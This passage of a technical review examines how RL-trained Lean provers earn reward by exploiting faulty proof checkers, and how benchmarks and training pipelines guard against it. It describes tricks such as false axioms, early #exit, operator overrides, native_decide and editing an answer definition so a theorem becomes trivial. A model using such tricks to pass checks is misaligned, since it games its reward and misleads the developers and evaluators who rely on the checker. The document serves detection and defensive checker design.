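```text
'putnam_1997_b5' depends on axioms:
  [propext, sorryAx, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

Lean printed this list, so it must have stored the theorem rather than dropped it. It also recorded the gap, which the scan for `sorry` missed. An axiom check catches a gap in a stored theorem, but for a dropped theorem the same command reports only that the name doesn't exist. Vamshi and Yang removed only proofs that depended on `sorryAx` and don't say whether Lean ever failed to find a theorem.

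### Invalid proofs from an interface that skipped the kernel

Some provers build a proof one tactic at a time and need feedback from Lean after each step. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small open prover of this type, with about a billion parameters. It sends each tactic to the Lean REPL, a program that applies the tactic and returns the remaining goals. When no goals remain, the proof looks complete.

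The older version of the REPL didn't use the kernel to check the terms that tactics produced in this mode. NanoProof found 12 invalid proofs that the REPL accepted for problems in MiniF2F's validation set. In the published example, the goal is to prove that x is 47/24, given some equations for a linear function and its inverse. The proof assumes that x is not 47/24 and leaves almost all the algebra to a single simplification step. When Lean compiles the same text as an ordinary file, it rejects the proof because it can't fill in a missing part of the term.

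A prover doesn't need much training to find a fault like this. The search tries many tactics and keeps any sequence that appears to finish the proof, so it can find a fault in the interface by accident. Kripner and Straka don't say whether proofs that relied on the fault also earned reward in training. They recompiled all of NanoProof's proofs as ordinary Lean code, so the fault didn't inflate the reported score.

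In April 2025 the REPL's developers made it check the whole proof after every tactic. This stopped the false acceptances but introduced false rejections. When a proof splits into two branches, the REPL doesn't carry progress on one branch over to the other. The whole proof therefore appears to have a gap from either branch, and the kernel rejects it. Kripner and Straka instead check only the new terms each tactic contributes. If each piece has the right type, so does the assembled proof. The total work also grows linearly with the proof's length instead of quadratically.

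### Ways to notice cheating during training

GasStationManager worried that training pipelines reward a model for breaking the proof checker, with no alert when it succeeds. One suggested remedy is to include "canaries", statements known to be false, in the training set. If the check accepts a proof of one, it is faulty. A variant is to include both a statement and its negation and look for accepted proofs of both.

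Rute doubted that a language model would attempt a blatantly false theorem, though it might attempt a subtler one. GasStationManager argued that if developers discard every model that a canary catches, they may end up selecting models that cheat only on other theorems.

Canaries would probably have helped Meituan anyway. A false axiom, a contradictory variable or an early `#exit` works just as well on a false theorem as on a true one, so by step 100, when nearly every problem in the sample had a passing "proof", at least some canaries should have had one too. Canaries would have been less useful against a trick that depends on the details of a particular problem.

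Another suggestion is to have a second language model read the proofs. GasStationManager gave the invalid MiniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Without access to Lean, both flagged the `apply?` line, but both also rejected a valid proof about numbers with exactly three divisors because they couldn't follow its chain of tactics. A second model could help choose which rewarded proofs to inspect, but its verdict shouldn't decide the reward.

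### Has a trained prover exploited a code override?

There seems to be no published case of a trained prover exploiting compiled code that disagrees with its definition. Meituan's model instead changed the code around the theorem, DeepSeek's used an ordinary tactic, and NanoProof benefited from a missing kernel check.

Trained provers use native evaluation. GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on Kimina-Prover's published MiniF2F solutions and found that 11 used `native_decide`, while the rest passed. One of the 11, which GasStationManager examined with o3's help, only counted the elements of a small set. Meituan's published examples include a proof outline that uses `native_decide` to show the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. `native_decide` isn't among the nine cheating patterns, so the repaired check may still have allowed it.

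No case is known, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred, because few people have looked. Vamshi and Yang printed the axioms of every accepted proof but reported only whether `sorryAx` was among them. Nobody seems to have published a systematic check of the native computations in a trained prover's output.

The known exploits of compiled code, such as the string-slicing "proof" from Trail of Bits, are demonstrations by people looking for bugs, sometimes with AI assistance. The same is true of Patrick Hulin's kernel bug, described in the Lean Language Reference. They show that exploits are possible, and a capable model could reproduce a published one, but they don't show that rewarding a prover for passing a faulty check would lead it to find one.

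However, a demonstrated trick can soon appear in training. In May 2025 Rute published the local instance that turns addition into multiplication and warned that reinforcement learning could find such exploits and apply them repeatedly. Ten months later, local instances were among the patterns Meituan found in its own model. It isn't known whether the model had seen the trick in its training text or found it by trial and error.

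Code overrides may have been absent because easier tricks were available. In Meituan's original setup, one line could make a theorem trivial, whereas exploiting an override takes several steps. Once developers block the easier tricks, training can reinforce those steps if the reward check still accepts native evaluation.

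## Which training and benchmark pipelines forbid these features

Benchmarks that score AI systems on open mathematical problems now publish strict rules for accepting a Lean proof, including a ban on native evaluation. Developers of trained provers usually report the size of the reward and the Lean version in their papers, but not whether a proof could earn the reward by running compiled code or declaring an axiom.

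The training rows in the table below draw on Ren and colleagues, ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) and *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), and Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Prover*. For scoring, *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describe checks designed to withstand cheating. "Not stated" means that the source describes a check but gives no rule on that point, though one may still exist.

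| Use | Pipeline | Lean version | Native evaluation | Custom axioms | Macros and notation | Unsafe code and overrides | Statement comparison | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| training | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from Ren and colleagues | 4.9.0 | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| training | *Seed-Prover* | 4.14.0 | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
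| training | *Seed-Prover 1.5* | 4.22.0 | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| training | *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, original check | 4.15 | not stated | let through | let through | let through | target theorem only | not stated |
| training | *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, repaired check | 4.15 | not stated | flags them | flags them | flags `unsafe` and `partial`; overrides not stated | syntax trees of problem and proof | not stated |
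| scores | *Seed-Prover 1.5* on Putnam problems | 4.22.0 | none in the proofs | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| scores | OEIS Open, from Adamczewski | not stated | rejects it | rejects them | not stated | SafeVerify rejects `unsafe`; no separate rule on overrides | types and definitions | yes |
| scores | FrontierMath Erdős, from Adamczewski and Bloom | not stated | rejects it | rejects them | not stated | no separate rule | statement and everything it depends on | yes |
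| library | Mathlib | current | forbids it | rejects them | allows them | allows overrides after review | people review statements | daily |

DeepSeek and ByteDance give these Lean versions for their evaluations and don't say whether training used the same ones.

### Reward checks used in training

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover received a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean verified and 0 otherwise, while Seed-Prover 1.5 received 1 or −1. Early in training, DeepSeek also penalized proofs that left out lemmas the model had planned, and ByteDance penalized the first Seed-Prover for starting the main theorem before writing any lemmas. These reward rules don't show whether "verified" means that the file compiled, that the proof had a clean axiom list or that it passed a full replay, and a model would learn different tricks under each check.

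The first Seed-Prover paper comes closest to explaining it. An appendix describes LooKeng, ByteDance's interface to Lean, whose `verify_proof` function (unrelated to Axiom Math's tool of the same name) runs a final check of the whole proof. LooKeng also uses Lean's elaboration record to prevent false acceptances with complex tactics, and the appendix gives `apply?` as an example of such a tactic. The paper appeared two months after Rute's warning about DeepSeek's `apply?` proofs. Its sample proofs end with `#print axioms`, but it doesn't list the axioms that ByteDance accepted. The team applied the definitional equality test that Thomas Zhu described to its final submissions, and the reward check may have been different.

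Three of the four provers used Lean versions older than 4.20.0, which fixed the `apply?` bug, and all four used versions from before the fixes for the array and string-slicing bugs. Keeping one version throughout a project is reasonable, because a new version of Lean or Mathlib can break proofs that used to work. But a check that accepts native evaluation on an old version may also accept proofs that exploit bugs fixed in later versions, and a model's training text may describe how to exploit them.

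Meituan's repaired check is the most detailed of these, and it still leaves native evaluation open. None of the nine patterns covers `native_decide`, and the line that uses it in Meituan's published proof outline is easy to repair:

```lean
have h_lcm : Nat.lcm 8 3 = 24 := by native_decide    -- as printed
have h_lcm : Nat.lcm 8 3 = 24 := by decide +kernel   -- same fact, no extra axiom
```

The claim is true and the use looks honest, but a reward check that accepts this line here would probably also accept it in a dishonest calculation, since the syntax tree looks much the same. Meituan has published the source code of its syntax check, so anyone can test whether it accepts such a line.

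A simple ban on axiom declarations would also interfere with Meituan's tree search. Once the model proves a lemma, the system shows it to the model as an axiom without its proof, to save space in a project that may run to thousands of lines. The safe way to combine this with an axiom check is to restore all the proofs at the end and require that the assembled theorem depend only on the three standard axioms.

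Some of Kimina-Prover's published MiniF2F proofs use `native_decide`, so the developers evidently didn't filter it out of that set. This doesn't show whether proofs that use it earned reward during training.

### OEIS Open and FrontierMath Erdős

OEIS Open consists of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which Google DeepMind researchers had collected and translated into Lean with the help of Gemini. A model can solve a problem by proving the conjecture or its negation. The model works for up to 72 hours with full access to a command line, so it could edit its own copy of Mathlib, the Lean installation or the file that states the conjecture.

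Adamczewski makes such tampering useless by splitting each attempt across three containers, isolated environments without network access.

1. The model writes its proof in the agent container. Only the Lean source text leaves it.
2. The compile container has a clean copy of Lean and turns the source into an `.olean` file. Any code in the submission that runs during the build runs here.
3. The scorer container compiles a trusted copy of the statement and uses SafeVerify to compare it with the submission.

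SafeVerify permits only the three standard axioms, which excludes `native_decide`.

This arrangement keeps hostile code away from the program that gives the verdict, but the scorer still loads an `.olean` file that the hostile build produced, so Böving's objection to loading such files applies.

As a cross-check, Adamczewski ran comparator on everything Claude Opus 4.8 had submitted. SafeVerify had accepted solutions to 147 conjectures. Comparator rejected the solutions to five of these conjectures, whose Lean statements had what Adamczewski calls an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because SafeVerify ran out of time or memory. Together, these changes lowered the score from 147 to 144. Adamczewski attributes none of the seven disagreements to cheating by the model. Future versions of the benchmark will use comparator.

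FrontierMath Erdős contains 68 conjectures that the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose from Paul Erdős's open problems. The model works in an agent container from which only source text leaves, and a second container checks that text by running comparator with an untouched copy of Lean. Neither container has network access.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe the attacks that this blocks, including altered definitions and the option `debug.skipKernelTC`. They write that `native_decide` fails because it introduces `Lean.ofReduceBool`. Lean used that axiom name before version 4.29, but the rule also works in later versions because it allows only the three standard axioms.

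They list the Lean kernel among the things they still trust. Since kernel bugs have got past comparator, additional kernels would be worth using here, and there would be few proofs to check. Each of the five AI systems tested had a budget of $300 per problem, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 3%, or about two problems. Running every available kernel on two proofs and having mathematicians reread the statements is little work when each success would be a new theorem.

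The library Formal Conjectures supplied 50 of the benchmark's statements. The other 18 came from an automatic translation process, and Bloom reviewed each one. One problem didn't fit the format because it asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number, so that the solver couldn't give a useless answer in place of a number.

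AlphaProof Nexus, the Google DeepMind system that first attempted the OEIS conjectures, used a format that needs more supervision. According to Adamczewski, the target theorem states that a truth value is equivalent to the conjecture, and the system may edit the truth value. Unless something restricts the choice to `True` and `False`, a solver could use the trick from comparator's Riemann example. SafeVerify checked the results, and people reviewed all 44 resolved conjectures. A reviewer looking at the truth value would notice this trick immediately.

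### Why PutnamBench scores are hard to compare

PutnamBench is the benchmark these provers most often share, but their scores on it come from different checks. Ren and colleagues used Lean 4.9.0, left out problems that didn't work in that version, attempted 649, and reported their result out of 658. The first Seed-Prover's score is out of 657 problems with Lean 4.14.0, and its successor's is out of 660 with Lean 4.22.0.

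Meituan's team checked the benchmark's official Lean statements against the original problems and replaced those that seemed not to match with statements written by its own model. The replacements may well be better, but the prover gets credit for proving statements that its developers' model wrote, and readers can't compare the resulting 41.5% directly with a score on the official statements.

Only *Seed-Prover 1.5* mentions native evaluation. In a footnote to its result on the 2025 Putnam competition, it says that the prover used no `native_decide` "in Putnam" and calls the tactic unsafe. "In Putnam" could mean all of PutnamBench or just the 2025 problems. The footnote describes the published proofs and doesn't say whether training would have rewarded `native_decide`.

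The benchmark's format creates a further opening if the check protects only the theorem. Many Putnam problems ask for an answer, and PutnamBench puts it in a definition above the theorem. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* prints an example from 1990, which gives the first terms of a sequence T and a rule for computing the rest. The task is to write T as the sum of two well-known sequences:

```lean
abbrev putnam_1990_a1_solution : (ℕ → ℤ) × (ℕ → ℤ) :=
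  (fun n : ℕ => (n)!, fun n : ℕ => 2 ^ n)
```

The answer is n! + 2ⁿ. A solver who could edit this definition could define one sequence by the rule in the problem and make the other always 0. The theorem's text would not change, but the theorem would mean only that T = T + 0. Meituan's original check would have accepted this because it compared only the target theorem. SafeVerify and comparator reject it if the reference file contains the correct answer. If the reference file leaves the answer open, a person has to judge the submitted answer.

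These differences can change a score considerably. When Vamshi and Yang removed PutnamBench proofs that depended on `sorryAx`, one result fell from 44 problems to 25. A table that compares provers should therefore list the checker, the Lean version and the permitted axioms beside each score. The simplest way to get comparable results is for one party to run the same check on every submission. The Lean FRO does this on its benchmark, lean-eval, where a problem counts as solved only when comparator accepts the proof.

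### Mathlib's rule

Mathlib doesn't allow `native_decide`. Rothgang's 2025 thread discussed a linter, a program that flags violations of a project's style rules, to enforce this.

A library has a stronger reason than most projects to exclude compiled evaluation. Thousands of theorems may depend on one of its lemmas, and if the lemma's proof used a native axiom, that axiom would appear in the axiom list of every theorem that depended on it. Authors who had never run compiled code would then have to explain the axiom, and their proofs would fail any check that permits only the three standard axioms.

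In other ways Mathlib is more permissive than a reward check should be. It contains macros, notation, custom tactics and code overrides, and relies on people to review each contribution before accepting it. The bad override for `Shrink` passed that review, but it couldn't make any theorem in Mathlib false because none used native evaluation. A training run produces far too many proofs for people to read, so a developer who copied only Mathlib's ban would still be exposed to false axioms and altered statements.

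### What strict checking costs during training

Chris Bailey objected to replaying full environments in a training loop because it is slow, and the measurements support him. On requests to Axiom Math's service, comparator's median time was about a hundred times that of verify_proof.

Even ordinary compilation takes substantial computing power at this scale. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) timed 10,000 proofs on a machine with 72 CPUs, running 64 copies of Lean in parallel. Elapsed time averaged 0.179 seconds per proof with the paper's own pipeline and 0.164 seconds with the Kimina Lean Server. Since 64 copies ran at once, each proof probably occupied one copy for around ten seconds. The 64 copies used the largest CPU allocation readily available on a university cluster. By comparison, Kimina-Prover used 640 CPU cores for verification during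 training, and an earlier DeepSeek prover used thousands for its tree search.

The paper's remedy is a model that runs on GPUs and predicts Lean's feedback. Such a model could safely be used to choose which proofs to send to Lean first. But if its predictions determined the reward, the prover could learn to exploit weaknesses in the predictor as well as in the checker.

Speed isn't a good enough reason to reward proofs on a weak check alone, because a prover learns whatever earns the reward. Running a strict checker after training can reveal that the model has learned to cheat, but by then computation has already been used to teach it to cheat. Meituan, for example, had to go back to step 80 of training.

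Much of the checking during training doesn't need to be strict, though. Seed-Prover 1.5 may call its tools up to 28 times in one attempt, and its average fell from about 15 calls to 10 during training. Many of these calls test whether a lemma works in Lean. Goedel-Prover-V2, as *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes it, also revises its proofs in response to compiler errors. A wrong result from one of these intermediate checks may waste an attempt, but it can't earn a reward if the finished proof must pass a strict check. The developer can therefore use the fastest available check for feedback and run the slow, strict one only on complete proofs before rewarding them.

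Comparator's running time may also depend less on proof length than one would expect. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) reports that Comparator took 155 seconds to accept an AI-assisted project with 22 files, 7,384 lines and ten main theorems. That is only about 60% longer than the median request to Axiom Math's service. The comparison is rough because the machines were different, but it suggests that much of the time goes into fixed work such as loading and exporting Mathlib. A training pipeline might be able to do this work once, from a trusted copy, and reuse the result for many proofs.

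That project used Lean 4.32.0, which has the kernel bug that Ramana Kumar later exploited, and its comparator run used only Lean's default kernel. Nothing suggests that the proofs exploit the bug, but rechecking them with a newer version would take a few minutes and rule it out.

### An illustration of two-stage checking

This example doesn't describe a real training run. Suppose each training step produces 8,192 proofs, the number DeepSeek used (256 problems with 32 attempts each), and a quarter of them pass a fast check. The developer has 640 CPU cores, each handling one proof at a time. Each checker takes the median time Axiom Math measured: 0.97 seconds for verify_proof, 10.1 for SafeVerify and 95.7 for comparator.

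| Policy | Total checking time | Elapsed time per step |
|---|---|---|
| verify_proof on every attempt | 2.2 hours | 12 seconds |
| verify_proof on every attempt, then SafeVerify on those that pass | 8.0 hours | 45 seconds |
| verify_proof on every attempt, then comparator on those that pass | 57 hours | 5.3 minutes |
| comparator on every attempt | 218 hours | 20 minutes |

The third policy gives the same protection against false acceptances as the fourth in about a quarter of the time. Real runs would take longer than these figures suggest, because some proofs take far more than the median time, and comparator may need more than one core.

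The saving shrinks as the model improves. Seed-Prover 1.5 passed about half of its training attempts at the start and nearly 90% after a thousand steps. If 90% of the attempts in this illustration passed the fast check, the third policy would take almost 19 minutes per step. Developers can offset this by removing problems that have become easy. When training the first Seed-Prover, ByteDance excluded problems the model could already prove more than a quarter of the time.

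To see what the second stage changes, take one theorem with 32 attempts, of which one is a valid proof, three use a trick that the fast check misses, and 28 fail. With the GRPO formula, the result is:

| Attempt | Score with the fast check only | Score with both checks |
|---|---|---|
| the valid proof | +2.6 | +5.6 |
| each of the three tricks | +2.6 | −0.2 |
| each failed attempt | −0.4 | −0.2 |

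With only the fast check, the update strengthens the trick three times as often as it strengthens the valid proof. With both checks, it strengthens only the valid proof.

If the group had contained no valid proof, all 32 attempts would have had the same reward, and GRPO would not have discouraged the trick. Seed-Prover 1.5 used VAPO, which compares the reward with a learned estimate of how well the model should do on the problem, so a failed trick can lower the score even when every other attempt fails.

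### Checking only a sample

A developer who can't run the strict check on every passing proof could run it on a random sample. In the illustration, where 2,048 proofs per step pass the fast check, a 10% sample would add only about half a minute of elapsed time.

This is more likely to catch a common trick than a rare one. If 20 of the 2,048 proofs use a trick, each has a 10% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If only two use it, the chance is 19%, and it takes about ten steps to reach 88%. Meanwhile, nearly every use of the trick would still earn a reward, so the trick would probably become more common before anyone noticed it.

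Checking a sample of proofs is therefore a good way to detect cheating but a poor way to decide rewards. The developer could penalize proofs that fail the check, but if a successful trick earns a reward of 1 and the sample catches a tenth of the tricks, the penalty would have to be greater than 9 to make the average reward for cheating negative (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0). Strict checkers sometimes reject valid proofs, and a model penalized that heavily for a naming problem might learn to avoid a good style of proof.

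A better compromise is to run SafeVerify on every proof that passes the fast check, then run comparator on a sample of the proofs that also pass SafeVerify. In the illustration, this would take a little over a minute per step. The comparator sample is meant to find exploits that SafeVerify misses, such as malformed `.olean` files.

Some of the delay may not slow training. Meituan trains asynchronously, so its system writes new proofs while another part updates the model. A proof could wait for its strict check while the GPUs work on other problems. But by the time the proof affected an update, it would come from an older version of the model. Meituan's algorithm already limits the influence of outdated samples, but a five-minute wait would make them more outdated.

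The developer also has to decide how to treat proofs whose strict check doesn't finish, as happened with some of Axiom Math's requests. Counting them as failures would teach the model to avoid proofs that are slow to check, which might be desirable in moderation but shouldn't happen by accident. Leaving them out of the training update avoids this, as long as someone tracks how many are left out.

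The most useful records from a two-stage check are the proofs that pass the fast stage and fail the strict one, since each results from either a trick or a fault in one of the checkers. An ordinary run should produce few enough for a person to read. A sudden increase would be a clearer warning than the rising pass rate that alerted Meituan, because a pass rate can also rise when the model gets better at mathematics.
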